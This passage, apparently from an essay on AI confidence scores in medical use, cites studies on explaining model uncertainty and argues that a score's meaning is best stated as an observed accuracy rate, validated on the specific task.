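Some participants in the medical experiment complained that they did not understand how the system had arrived at its scores. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know this, and to see the evidence behind a score. But such explanations may change little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI showed high certainty, but explaining the AI's uncertainty did not change their confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

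A short statement of what a confidence score means may be more useful than an explanation of where the doubt comes from. "Out of 100 answers to medical questions with this score, about 85 were right" rules out the other meanings that the interviewees gave to "85% confident". It also makes clear that about 15 were wrong.

A developer can write that sentence only after testing the score on medical questions. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that developers not present a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability without validating it for the specific task and setting. If a developer has tested the score only on trivia, the honest way to label a medical answer is to state that nobody knows how often such answers are right.
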